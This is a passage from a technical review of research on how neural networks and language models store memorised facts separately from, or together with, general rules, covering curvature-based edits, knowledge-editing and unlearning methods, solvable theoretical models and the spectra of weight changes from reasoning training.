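Two of the three settings used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. In one setting, the training set also contained 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the other, 10% of the ordinary pictures had wrong labels. Both networks learned every training label, including the random and wrong ones.

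The third setting used a small transformer and a regression task. Each prompt lists pairs of x and y, where y = w · x for some hidden vector w, and the model must predict the last y. The general solution is to infer w from the pairs in the prompt. But the training prompts drew on a fixed set of w's. When that set was small, the model first improved on new w's, then got worse on them as it memorised the training set.

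| What the network memorised | Where the edit separated it | Where the edit failed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise images | First layer | Last layer |
| Wrong labels | First layer (partly), a late layer if the Fisher information came from clean data | The network as a whole, if the Fisher information came from all the data |
| Regression tasks | Feed-forward layer of the second block | The other five attention and feed-forward layers |

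In the first-layer experiment on noise images mentioned in the first section, the edited network kept only about 45 directions. A standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights in its first layer, so roughly a tenth of the directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on ordinary pictures. However, the edited network still gave almost 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained on, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

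In the last layer, accuracy on noise images and on ordinary pictures rose together as k increased. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of the two kinds of image have merged by that layer. If the network has memorised the label "frog" for a noise image, that image probably reaches the last layer with much the same features as a picture of a real frog. The memory could then be stored entirely in earlier layers, so failing to separate the two kinds of content in one layer does not show that the layer stores both.

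The first-layer edit could also uncover the correct answer for mislabelled pictures. The full network gave the true label for none of them. The edited network gave it much more often than chance, although it still reproduced some of the wrong labels.

The regression task comes closest to the contrast between recall and reasoning, because the general method works from information in the prompt, while the memorised w's are stored answers. Editing the second block's feed-forward layer improved predictions for new w's and worsened them for memorised ones. The edit recovered about half of what the model had lost since its best point in training. The same edit to the second block's attention layer worsened both kinds of prediction. The feed-forward layers in the first and third blocks behaved like the attention layers, so memory separated in only one layer of this three-block model. This result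 doesn't support a general division in which feed-forward layers memorise and attention layers reason.

### The split depends on the data behind the curvature

Fisher information is an average over whatever examples the researcher supplies. Bernstein and colleagues computed it once from correctly labelled pictures only and once from a sample of the full training set, a tenth of which had wrong labels. The choice of examples made little difference in the first layer, but in a convolutional layer near the end of the network, using only correctly labelled pictures separated true labels from memorised ones much better. When they edited all layers together, the top directions computed from correctly labelled pictures mostly served the real task, while those computed from the full sample mixed the task with the memorised labels.

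This follows from the averaging argument. A direction that the model uses only for mislabelled pictures has almost no curvature if the sample contains none of those pictures. If they make up 10% of the sample, such directions can rank high enough for the edit to keep them.

This is awkward in practice, because a clean sample requires knowing in advance what the model has memorised. Merullo and colleagues collected their statistics from about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training mixtures, which is closer to the full version than to the clean one. Their edit still worked, perhaps because memorised passages made up far less than a tenth of that text.

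Because the curvature depends on the data, one could also test why the edit harmed arithmetic. The test would recompute the curvature on text full of sums, where the directions used for arithmetic should have higher curvature, then repeat the edit and check whether the model can still do arithmetic. If it can, the original damage came from the choice of text and not from a link between arithmetic and memory.

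### How many examples share a direction

The averaging argument assumes that many examples share the top directions and few share the bottom ones. To check this, Bernstein and colleagues computed a participation ratio for each eigenvector. If cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes along the eigenvector, the ratio for n examples is

(Σcᵢ)² / (n Σcᵢ²)

It equals 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. For four examples that contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is 16 / (4 × 10) = 0.4.

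In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Ordinary pictures contributed most of the curvature at the top and noise images most of it at the bottom, as the argument predicts.

There was no such split with wrong labels, as correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum. A likely reason is that a mislabelled frog is still an ordinary picture of a frog. The Fisher information also depends on the network's predictions, not the training labels, so the calculation doesn't mark the picture as unusual. Noise images have unusual pixels as well as arbitrary labels, so some of their clean separation may come from how they look rather than from the network having memorised them.

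One possible reason the first-layer edit suppresses wrong labels is that they are more easily disrupted than correct ones. A wrong label is an exception to what the shared features predict, so it may depend on a precise combination of many weights and fail first when any of them are removed. In that case, the edit would separate wrong labels from correct ones even though both use the same directions.

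Bernstein and colleagues also removed the directions that mattered most for one example at a time. Removing nine directions for a single noise image cut accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new ordinary pictures fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. Removing nine directions for a mislabelled picture left 99.8% of the wrong labels in place. The assumption that memories are nearly orthogonal therefore seems to hold for wrong labels but fails for noise images, whose memories overlap with one another but hardly at all with the rest of what the model learned.

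### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues solved a linear model exactly to show how deleting memorised content can improve predictions. Each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers with variance 1 that identify the example but are unrelated to the correct answer. Informative feature i equals +μᵢ or −μᵢ, and the correct value of output i is +aᵢ or −aᵢ with the same sign. In the training data, the sign of output i is flipped with probability ρᵢ. The model is fitted to n training examples by least squares and then tested on new examples with correct labels.

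The result follows in four steps:

1. On average, the flips shrink an output to (1 − 2ρᵢ) times its correct value. The remaining variation is noise with variance 4aᵢ²ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ). Call the sum of these variances over all outputs Tr(Σ).
2. The informative features can fit the shrunken outputs perfectly, so the barcodes have only noise left to fit. The informative features also use up r of the n degrees of freedom in the data, leaving n − r.
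3. In a finite sample, the noise happens to correlate with the barcodes, and least squares exploits this. The squared barcode coefficients add up, on average, to Tr(Σ) · d/(n − r − d − 1), by a standard formula for the inverse of a random covariance matrix.
4. A new example has fresh barcodes, independent of its label. Since each has variance 1, they add exactly that sum to the expected squared error.

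Deleting the barcode coefficients after training removes this error:

risk reduction = Tr(Σ) · d / (n − r − d − 1)

With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 200, the fraction is 200/789, so the deletion lowers the expected error by about 25% of the label-noise variance. If every aᵢ is 1 and 10% of signs are flipped, the noise variance is 0.36 per output and the expected error falls by about 0.09. With 10,000 examples, the fraction shrinks to 2%, because chance correlations are weaker in larger samples. The formula holds only if n − r exceeds d + 1.

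This calculation assumes that one knows which features are barcodes. An edit based on curvature has to guess from the ranking. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature along a feature is its variance, so informative features with μ² well above 1 rank above the barcodes. But the ranking comes from a finite sample, in which the barcodes' variances spread out into a bulk. An informative feature separates from this bulk only if

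μ² > 1 + √(d/(n − r))

which is about 1.45 for the numbers above. This is the same kind of threshold that a weak pattern must pass to produce an outlier in a random matrix. A feature with a variance of 1.3 has more variance than any barcode, yet its direction mixes with theirs, and an edit that discards the bulk discards much of the feature too.

The threshold doesn't depend on aᵢ, the size of the output that the feature predicts. A feature could completely determine an important output and still fall into the bulk because it varies too little. A rarely needed rule of inference is at risk for this reason. Whether the edit helps depends on how much noise there is to remove. Keeping every direction is best when few labels are flipped, but keeping an intermediate number gives the lowest error when many are.

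The barcode model also has no term for the loss from deleting a useful memorised fact, such as a country's capital. Its barcodes are useless on new examples by construction, so deleting them can only help. The next section covers solvable models of facts and rules.

### Writing new facts into flat directions

If flat directions matter little to general abilities, an editor should be able to add facts there safely. This is the idea behind CrispEdit, the method of Ikram and colleagues whose main result appeared in the previous section. To teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 facts, they trained only five feed-forward matrices, in layers 19 to 23, and removed the sharp part of every update. Varying how much of the total curvature the updates had to avoid gives a more informative test than a single setting:

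| Curvature avoided | ZsRE facts learned, % | GSM8K after, % | CounterFact facts learned, % | GSM8K after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 50.0 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 77.4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| 70% | 80.5 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| 90% | 71.2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| 99% | 37.8 | 73.0 | 51.6 | 76.5 |

The original model scored 73.5% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Ikram and colleagues used 200 questions per benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse without protection is far too large to be chance. Unprotected training also taught the model fewer facts. Sample outputs suggest this is because the model often repeated the new answer over and over, which the grader marked wrong.

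At the other extreme, confining updates to the flattest directions left too little room, so the model learned only about half as many ZsRE facts as at the best setting. New facts evidently fit most easily into directions with low but not negligible curvature.

Only 100 Wikipedia samples were enough reference text to keep the GSM8K score at 75%, though with 10 samples it fell to 57.5%. Wikipedia contains few worked mathematics problems, so the sharp directions that support mathematics are apparently also used in processing ordinary text.

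Training one well-chosen layer, without using curvature, also gave this protection. It taught the model 69.5% of the ZsRE facts and left GSM8K at 75.5%. CrispEdit's advantage over this method grew with the number of edits. After 10,000 edits, CrispEdit had taught 77.4% of the facts, compared with 53.5% for the single-layer method, and both models still scored above 70% on GSM8K. In the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, CrispEdit preserved GSM8K after 3,000 ZsRE edits, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 48.3% to 32.8%.

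Editing facts interfered with other facts about similar subjects far more than with mathematical problem-solving. Ikram and colleagues tested CounterFact prompts about similar subjects, whose answers the edits should not have changed. The score fell from 89.4% to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the GSM8K score did not fall. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop after writing facts into weak singular directions. This is a dissociation in one direction, but much the same pattern could arise without a separate store for facts, because the control prompts closely resemble the edited ones and mathematics problems do not.

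Such a drop does not prove that the old facts are gone, either. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) followed a pretrained language model as it learned new facts. Recall of old facts started at 87%, rose briefly to about 93%, and then collapsed. Removing only the strongest singular component of each weight update kept recall near its original level, while removing a random rank-one matrix of the same size made no difference. Removing the strongest component also lowered recall of the new facts, so that component carried part of what the new facts had in common. Most of the old facts were apparently still in the weights, hidden by one shared shift towards the new answers.

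### Erasing chosen memories

*AI Engram* (named after the neuroscientist's term for a physical memory trace) tackles the opposite task of removing a particular set of memories. The method runs the model on target examples and on reference examples that it should still handle. For each weight matrix W, it records how far the layer's inputs extend along every direction, as a matrix Σ⁺ for the targets and Σ⁻ for the references. The part it attributes to the targets is

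W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where † denotes a generalised inverse. Subtracting W⁺, or some multiple of it, erases the memory without further training.

Suppose a layer has two input directions. The targets have a total squared length of 1 along the first and 4 along the second, while the references have 9 and 1. The formula assigns 1/10 of the response along the first direction to the targets and 4/5 of the response along the second. Subtracting these shares leaves 90% of the first response and 20% of the second. The method therefore weakens directions to different degrees and doesn't need the two sets of inputs to be orthogonal.

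*AI Engram* proves that the formula follows from K-FAC, an approximation of curvature, if sensitivity is the same in every output direction. Under that assumption, the curvature reduces to the input covariance. But unlike the curvature edit, the method needs a list of what to forget, so it doesn't test whether memories are flat on average.

The method worked well for whole classes of images. In a network trained on 100 classes, removing one class lowered accuracy on closely related classes by an average of 0.8 percentage points and left the others almost unchanged. The test on facts used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on all the authors, the researchers erased a tenth of the data. Word-for-word memorisation fell to 0.03 on a scale where 0 matches a model that never saw the erased data and 1 matches the model before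 erasure. The model kept 86% of its original score on the remaining authors and real-world knowledge. Attacks that try to detect erased training data still succeeded more often against this method than against the best methods based on further training.

In *AI Engram*, editing only the query, key and gate matrices achieved the same overall score as editing all the matrices, while editing only the others mostly failed. The paper concludes that the memories are stored in the query, key and gate matrices. But the strength of each matrix's edit was proportional to the relative size of W⁺ there, so these matrices also received the strongest edits. Editing the other matrices may have failed partly because those edits were weaker.

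A more basic problem with using this method to locate memories is that it would produce a W⁺ even for a matrix of random numbers, because the formula multiplies W by a filter that depends only on the inputs. Successful erasure shows a form of input separation, in which the model handles questions about the chosen authors through partly distinct input directions. It does not show that the facts are stored in W⁺. The evaluation also did not test mathematics or logic, so it leaves open whether reasoning would survive.

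### From random labels to real facts

Random labels make memorisation easy to measure, but they are a poor substitute for facts. A wrong label belongs to one picture and contradicts a rule the network has learned, whereas a fact such as the capital of France appears in thousands of sentences without contradicting anything. Averaging therefore does not suppress the fact as it suppresses a single example. The experiments with noise images are weaker still because their inputs are also strange.

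*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested how much this strangeness matters for text. They trained language models on 20,000 simple children's stories plus 100 items that appeared 128 times each. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one version and stories with random strings of tokens attached in the other. They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switched those neurons off. One method removed the random strings with little damage to the model. On ordinary stories, that method removed less of the memorised text, and both methods did more damage. During training, the model's error on the repeated stories fell together with its error on new ones, whereas networks usually fit random labels in a separate, later phase.

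Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorised text in its own orthogonal subspace. Training favours small weights, and reusing existing features takes less weight than building new ones. This is the most direct theoretical argument against a clean partition so far, though it depends on the simplified model's assumptions. The experiment removed whole neurons, and directions that combine many neurons might separate memorised text better. The OLMo-2 results suggest that they do, since the curvature edit removed most of the natural passages the model had memorised, although it also raised perplexity by a fifth.

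Memorised answers can also depend on the computations used for reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with wrong answers for 5% of the training questions. The addition model first learned to give the correct sum even for the questions with wrong answers, and later memorised the wrong answers. After that, its middle layers still computed the correct result. When the researchers read out the first digit of the answer from the third of four layers, they found the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. In the last layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

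For the questions about people, Du and colleagues removed the intermediate answer (the name of Adam's mentor) from the model's internal state. This substantially impaired recall of the memorised wrong answers, though less than it impaired correct reasoning. A model that had only stored the wrong final answers would not have needed the intermediate one.

If facts in large models work this way too, removing the memorised exception could leave the reasoning intact, but damaging the reasoning would usually damage the memory built on it. The first half of a double dissociation would therefore be easier to find than the second. The comparison is closest for facts that a model combines with others to answer a question, and much weaker for an isolated fact such as a country's capital, which requires no intermediate result.

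## Theories of how rules and facts share one set of weights

It is hard to test whether facts and rules have to share directions in a trained language model, because nobody has a full list of what the model has stored. Several groups have therefore studied models simple enough to solve mathematically. Facts and rules are separate in some of these models, while in others a single component holds both a fact and the inference drawn from it.

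### A matrix full of unrelated facts

The simplest such model is the linear associative memory. Give every input (a city, say) a vector e and every output (its mayor) a vector u, and add up one rank-one matrix per fact:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_p e_pᵀ

A lookup of city k multiplies W by e_k and chooses the output vector with the largest dot product with the result. If the inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, We_k is exactly u_k. But a d-dimensional space holds only d orthogonal inputs, so each fact takes up a whole input direction. If the outputs are orthogonal unit vectors too, all the singular values equal 1, and no small set of components holds most of the facts. Facts with a common pattern need less room. A thousand cities that all map to "France" would fit in one component, because their outputs are the same.

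More than d facts fit if the inputs may overlap slightly. With random unit vectors, the correct output scores about 1, and a wrong one gets a random score of typical size √p/d. The highest of p wrong scores is about √(2 ln p) times that size. The correct scores also vary, and the lowest falls below 1 by about the same amount. Errors therefore begin when 2√(2 ln p) · √p/d reaches 1, at p ln p = d²/8.

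Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, obtain this limit for the simple sum and show that the best possible matrix reaches

p ln p = d²/2.

The best matrix keeps nearly all the correct scores just above the highest wrong ones, so it uses little capacity on facts it already recalls correctly. For d = 4,096, it stores about 630,000 facts, compared with about 170,000 for the simple sum.

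Giorlandino and colleagues made the problem solvable by giving each input its own set of competing outputs, and proved the limit for that version. Barnfield and colleagues, working in parallel, proved it for the original problem, where all inputs share the same outputs. Both results apply to very large matrices. In simulations, smaller matrices stored somewhat more facts than the formula predicts.

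Recording which of p outputs belongs to each of p inputs takes about p log₂ p bits, so the limit is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate a higher capacity for whole transformers, about 2 bits per parameter after long training on synthetic facts. A transformer can store more per parameter because it also trains its embeddings and has nonlinear layers, while the associative memory uses random vectors.

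Giorlandino and colleagues predict that when a memory is full, the singular values of its weight matrix W, scaled so that the largest is 2, have density √(4 − σ²)/π, known as the quarter-circle law. They derived this with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous but has proved exact in many problems, and their simulations match it closely. The same curve is the Marchenko–Pastur law for a square matrix, so a matrix that stores as many facts as it can hold has the spectrum of a matrix of random numbers. Discarding the bulk of that spectrum as noise would therefore discard the facts. The match with a random matrix depends on embeddings that vary equally in all directions. Unequal variation would change the spectrum of W but not its capacity.

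The weaker half of the components adds little capacity. The best matrix with half the full rank stores about nine-tenths as much as the best full-rank matrix, and the best with a quarter of the rank stores about six-tenths. These figures apply to matrices optimised at the lower rank. Truncating a full-rank matrix after training would probably lose more, because its correct scores barely exceed the incorrect ones.

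### Whether a full memory has room for a rule

In the example with d = 4,096, there are about 150 facts per input direction, and the facts use every direction. A rule stored in the same matrix would have to respond to directions the facts also use, so input separation fails. Output separation fails for the same reason.

Matrix separation is still possible. The space of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has about 17 million dimensions, and the 630,000 rank-one facts span less than 4% of them. Another component B can therefore be orthogonal to every fact, so that u_kᵀBe_k = 0 for every k.

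Such a component leaves the score of every correct answer unchanged, but it can still raise the score of a wrong answer, because u_jᵀBe_k need not be zero when j and k differ. Only B = 0 would leave every score unchanged, since the inputs and the outputs each span the whole space. B therefore acts as noise on the facts, and it is harmless only while it is small compared with their margins, which are themselves small near capacity.

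When a model stores far fewer facts than it could, input separation takes up little capacity if the rule needs few directions. Reserving 1% of the input and output directions for a rule would leave the facts a matrix 99% as large on each side, with about 98% of the capacity. Training may not reserve directions this way, however, because the proof by Ghosal and colleagues described above suggests that gradient descent tends to reuse existing features.

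### A rule and its exceptions in one network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a network that must learn a rule and store facts at the same time. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule, which is the sign of w · x for one hidden vector w. With probability ε, the label is a coin flip, which stands for a fact. The network isn't told which labels follow the rule. Farné and colleagues measure how often it gets the rule's label wrong on new inputs and how often it gets the facts from training wrong. A network that knew only the rule would get half the facts wrong.

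During training, the facts are indistinguishable from label noise, much as in the barcode model above, but forgetting them now counts as a failure.

A linear classifier has to compromise, because the only vector that gives the rule exactly ignores the facts. Kernel regression has more room. It predicts a label by adding up the similarities between an input and all the training inputs, each with a learned weight. Farné and colleagues show that, for many kernels in high dimensions, only two numbers matter, so one can take the similarity to be

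K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is x · x′/d, the normalised dot product of the two inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, two different random inputs have a ρ of about 0.03 in size, so ρ² is about 0.001. When a training input appears again, ρ is about 1. The quadratic term is therefore almost zero for new inputs and large for familiar ones. It gives each training example a private tag, while the linear term carries the rule.

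The tags also affect how well the network learns the rule. Kernel ridge regression, the version with squared error, adds a penalty λ on large weights, which enters the calculation as an extra λ in the similarity of each training example with itself. The quadratic term adds μ⋆² in the same place. The rule that the network learns thus depends on the sum λ + μ⋆², and by Farné and colleagues' solution the best value of that sum is

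λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If μ⋆² equals the right-hand side, the best penalty is zero. The network then fits every training label, so it recalls all the facts and learns the rule as well as any kernel of this type can. If μ⋆² is smaller, learning the rule as well as possible requires a positive penalty, and the network fails to recall some of the facts. If μ⋆² is larger, the network can recall every fact but learns the rule less well.

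Suppose that 10% of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 training examples per dimension. A linear classifier with the best penalty gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, close to the 20.1% minimum for any method. By the paper's formulas, it also gets about 24% of the facts wrong. A kernel with the right μ⋆² has the same 20.8% error rate on new inputs but gets all the facts right.

Farné and colleagues' equations determine what would happen if parts of the trained network were deleted, although they don't perform the deletions. Without the quadratic term, predictions for new inputs would hardly change, but the error rate on facts would rise from zero to the linear classifier's 24%. Without the linear term, accuracy on new inputs would fall to chance, but the network would still recall about 96% of the facts. This is a double dissociation in a solvable model, and it depends on a linear rule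 and on facts that have nothing in common. It separates parts of the function, not individual weights, because one set of output weights produces both terms in the equivalent network of random hidden units.

Memorising facts may also limit how fast the network can learn the rule. With squared loss, the network's error on new inputs falls as 1/√n for n training examples, while the best possible method achieves 1/n. Whether any network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts is an open question.

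Farné and colleagues then used real images. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 cars with random labels. They trained networks, froze everything except the output weights, and refitted those with different penalties. In a four-layer network, the output weights that were best for telling cats from dogs still gave every car its random label. With random, untrained features, the best output weights for the rule mislabeled many of the cars. Learned features can evidently support both the rule and the facts at once. But cars look different from cats and dogs, so the network could tell the facts from the rule examples by appearance, as was also possible with the noise images in the curvature experiments. The theory sets a harder task, because its facts and rule examples come from the same distribution.

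### A look-up path and a rule path

In the previous model, the labels determined which examples were facts, but the same training data can also allow two solutions. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) uses a task with 16 keys and 8 "anchors", each standing for a fixed shuffling of the keys. Given a key and two anchors, the model must apply both shufflings in order. Training covers 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors, and the test uses the other 19. A model can memorise the answers for each training pair, or learn the shufflings and combine them.

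For the theory, Ali gives each solution its own weights. For key k and anchors i and j, the output is

Mᵢⱼe_k + (uⱼᵀW₂uᵢ) W₁e_k

where e_k is the embedding of the key and uᵢ and uⱼ are those of the anchors. The first term is a look-up path with a separate d × d matrix for every pair of anchors, which makes M²d² parameters for M anchors. The second is a rule path with two shared matrices, or 2d² parameters. With 8 anchors and d = 64, the look-up path has 262,144 parameters and the rule path 8,192.

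The look-up path learns faster than the rule path, although it is much larger. Ali proves that, near the start of training, the look-up path's speed does not depend on γ, the scale of the random starting weights, while the rule path's speed is proportional to γ². The rule path multiplies two matrices, so the gradient for each is proportional to the other, and both change slowly while they are small. With d = 64, γ = 0.8 and anchor embeddings of length one, the rule path learns about 100 times more slowly.

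A second theorem states that weight decay leads the model to learn the rule if the decay takes effect after the look-up path has fitted the data but before the rule path would have. The decay shrinks the look-up matrices, so training error rises again, and the rule path can then reduce it.

The proofs treat attention as linear, omit the feed-forward layers, and approximate training by its behaviour near the starting weights. The second theorem has more serious problems than the first, which is about learning speeds. For a given key, the rule path always outputs a multiple of the same vector, W₁e_k, and the anchors change only the multiplier. It can therefore rank at most two answers first, one when the multiplier is positive and another when it is negative, although the task can require any of 16. The proof also doesn't explain why the look-up path, which is still much faster, would not refit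 the training pairs once the weight decay stops. Neither theorem is evidence that transformers separate the two solutions, because the model has separate paths by definition.

A real two-layer transformer showed the predicted timing. With weight decay in only the first quarter of training, accuracy on new pairs was 15%, the same as with no weight decay. With weight decay in only the second quarter, accuracy reached 93%, about as high as with weight decay throughout (91%). The effect did not appear in modular addition, where constant weight decay produced the general solution about five times sooner than weight decay limited to a window.

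A fifth of the way through training, Ali also measured how evenly the singular values of the value matrices were spread, using the ratio (Σσ)²/Σσ², which runs from 1, when one component dominates, to 64, when all are equal. Without weight decay, the ratio averaged 42 and the models memorised. At the best weight decay setting, it was about 33, and accuracy on new pairs was 93%. With the strongest weight decay, it was 22, and accuracy fell to about 11%. A more concentrated spectrum therefore did not always indicate that a model had learned a general rule.

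### Facts arranged for inference

An associative memory treats its input and output vectors as arbitrary labels, but a transformer learns its embeddings. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that learning the embeddings leads to another kind of storage, which they call geometric memory. In geometric memory, related items receive similar embeddings even if they never appear together in training, and the model can draw inferences from this similarity.

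A chain of three items, A–B–C, shows how this can happen. Below, a 1 means the training data link two items. For simplicity, each item is also linked to itself.

```
        stored links        strongest component

        A   B   C             A      B      C
A       1   1   0            0.60   0.85   0.60
B       1   1   1            0.85   1.21   0.85
C       0   1   1            0.60   0.85   0.60
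```

The data never link A and C, and their score in the full matrix is zero. In the strongest component alone, their score is 0.60, while A and an item from an unconnected chain would still score zero. By blurring the individual links, this component records which items belong to the same chain. It also contributes most of the score for the stored link between A and B, so removing it would damage both recall of that link and the inference about A and C.

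Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on large graphs, each with many separate chains starting from one root. Models memorised all the links. For 75% of the chains, they also learned to name the first item after the root when given the last item. On the remaining chains, a model that relied on look-up would have to follow the links back one at a time, for up to ten steps, without writing any of them down. Models still reached up to 100% accuracy on these chains, in graphs of up to 50,000 items.

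In the models' embeddings, the first and last items of a chain lay closer together than items from different chains, even when the models were trained only on single links. Models with frozen embeddings failed to learn the path task, which suggests that the inference requires this arrangement.

The reason this arrangement forms is less clear. On small graphs, look-up storage appeared after two training steps and geometric storage only after about 100. On sparse graphs, geometric storage was not much more compact than look-up storage. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also accept that look-up adequately describes how unconnected facts are stored. Their evidence of inference comes from artificial graphs, so it doesn't establish how much of a language model's knowledge is stored geometrically. Where knowledge is stored this way, changing one fact could disturb others, because an item's embedding reflects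 all its links.

Learned embeddings can also store facts separately from the procedure that retrieves them. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider N people and R relations, such as birthplace and occupation. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all NR facts with embeddings whose dimension grows only as R log N. Each person's embedding contains a code for each of the R answers. A small feed-forward layer selects the code for the relation being queried and stores no facts itself. The model has about as many parameters as a look-up table, nearly all of them in the embeddings.

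Training produced solutions of this kind. After training a model on one set of facts, the researchers froze its feed-forward layer and gave the people new embeddings for an entirely different set of facts. The layer retrieved these without further training, so it had learned a general method of selection. The facts were therefore in the embeddings and the procedure was in the feed-forward layer. This division does not require separate subspaces within either matrix. However, the procedure only retrieves facts, which is much simpler than most reasoning.

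The division is harder to maintain when a question has several steps, as in "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model answering in a single pass needs either large embeddings or many weights elsewhere. One of their constructions stores the answer to every possible chain of k relations in the person's embedding, which for ten relations and three steps means 1,000 answers instead of ten. The other stores the facts in wide feed-forward layers, where the same matrices hold the facts and carry out the steps. A model that writes out the intermediate answers needs neither, because it can use the same small selector at each step, and this makes its facts and procedure easier to keep apart.

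### One component for a fact and its implication

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct theoretical reason to expect that a fact and an inference share a singular component. The researchers fine-tuned five language models on statements about invented people. For 20% of the people, the training data included both a fact, such as the city they live in, and an implication, such as the language they speak. For the rest, it included only the fact, and the researchers tested whether the models could supply the implication.

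When the link was real, as between Paris and French, the models almost always ranked the correct answer first of ten candidates. They also learned links with no causal basis, such as between a person's country and the programming language they use. Huang and colleagues call this hallucination and attribute it to the same mechanism as the valid inference. Results were less uniform for these invented links. The average rank of the answer, counting first place as 0, was below 1 in ten of the 20 combinations of model and invented link. A model that could identify only the type of answer would average 2, and three combinations did no better than that.

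Their explanation concerns the product of an attention layer's value and output matrices. Take two people, with one unknown entry:

```
                   Alice    Raul

lives in Paris       1        1
speaks French        1        ?
```

If a single trained matrix represents the product, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 if the unknown entry is 0 and 4 if it is 1, so the matrix stores nothing about Raul's language. If the layer has separate value and output matrices, as real transformers do, training favours a small sum of singular values in their product. The singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62 if the entry is 0, which sum to 2.24, and 2 and 0 if it is 1, which sum to 2, so the model fills in "speaks French".

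The completed matrix has rank one, so one singular component stores where both people live, what Alice speaks, and the inference about Raul. Removing that component to delete the facts would also delete the inference. The calculation would be the same if the second row were "codes in Java", because the singular values don't depend on whether the implication makes sense.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a one-layer model with linear attention. They define the margin as the score of the correct implication minus the highest score of any wrong answer, scaled so that every training example has a margin of at least 1. If m people in each group have both statements in the training data and m′ have only the fact, the margin for the untrained implications is at least √(m/m′) or 1, whichever is smaller. For the experiment's split of 20% and 80%, this lower bound is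 0.5. With a single combined matrix, some wrong implication always scores as high as the right one, although both versions of the model can represent the same functions.

For the version with separate matrices, the proof assumes a fixed attention pattern and does not cover deeper models. It also applies only to implications that follow a pattern across many people. An isolated fact, such as the name of a city's mayor, is not part of such a pattern, so the proof does not rule out that a separate component stores it.

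## What training for reasoning changes in the spectrum

The solvable models learn facts and rules together, starting from random weights. Developers usually train language models for reasoning after pretraining has supplied most of the models' knowledge. Researchers can therefore compare a weight matrix before and after reasoning training to see which directions changed.

Developers mainly use two methods to train models for reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

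### Decomposing the change

If W₀ is the matrix before training and W₁ the matrix after it, the change is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) explains why one should apply the SVD to ΔW and not to W₁. The starting weights partly determine the singular directions of W₁, and subtracting them leaves only what training added. A small example shows how much this matters:

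```
   before          after          change

 [ 3   0 ]     [ 3    0.1 ]     [ 0    0.1 ]
 [ 0   1 ]     [ 0.1  1   ]     [ 0.1  0   ]
```

Training connected each input to an output it did not affect before, but it changed the singular values only slightly, from 3 and 1 to about 3.005 and 0.995. Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry instead would have moved each singular value by 0.1, twenty times as much.

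The idea that ΔW might be simple predates RLVR. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions in weight space with which training can do nearly as well as it would with all of them. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) traces the observation that fine-tuning changes are low-rank back to Li and colleagues (2018) and Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021). Hu and colleagues (2022) used this observation in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. At rank one, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified single layer that the rank limits how far LoRA training can move the model's output probabilities.

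A low intrinsic dimension means that a pretrained model needs to change little to do a task, but it does not limit how many of the existing weights the task uses.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that RLVR avoids the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. They compared publicly released models with their starting points in several ways:

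- **Rotation:** the principal angles between the strongest singular directions before and after training, which are zero if the subspace has not moved.
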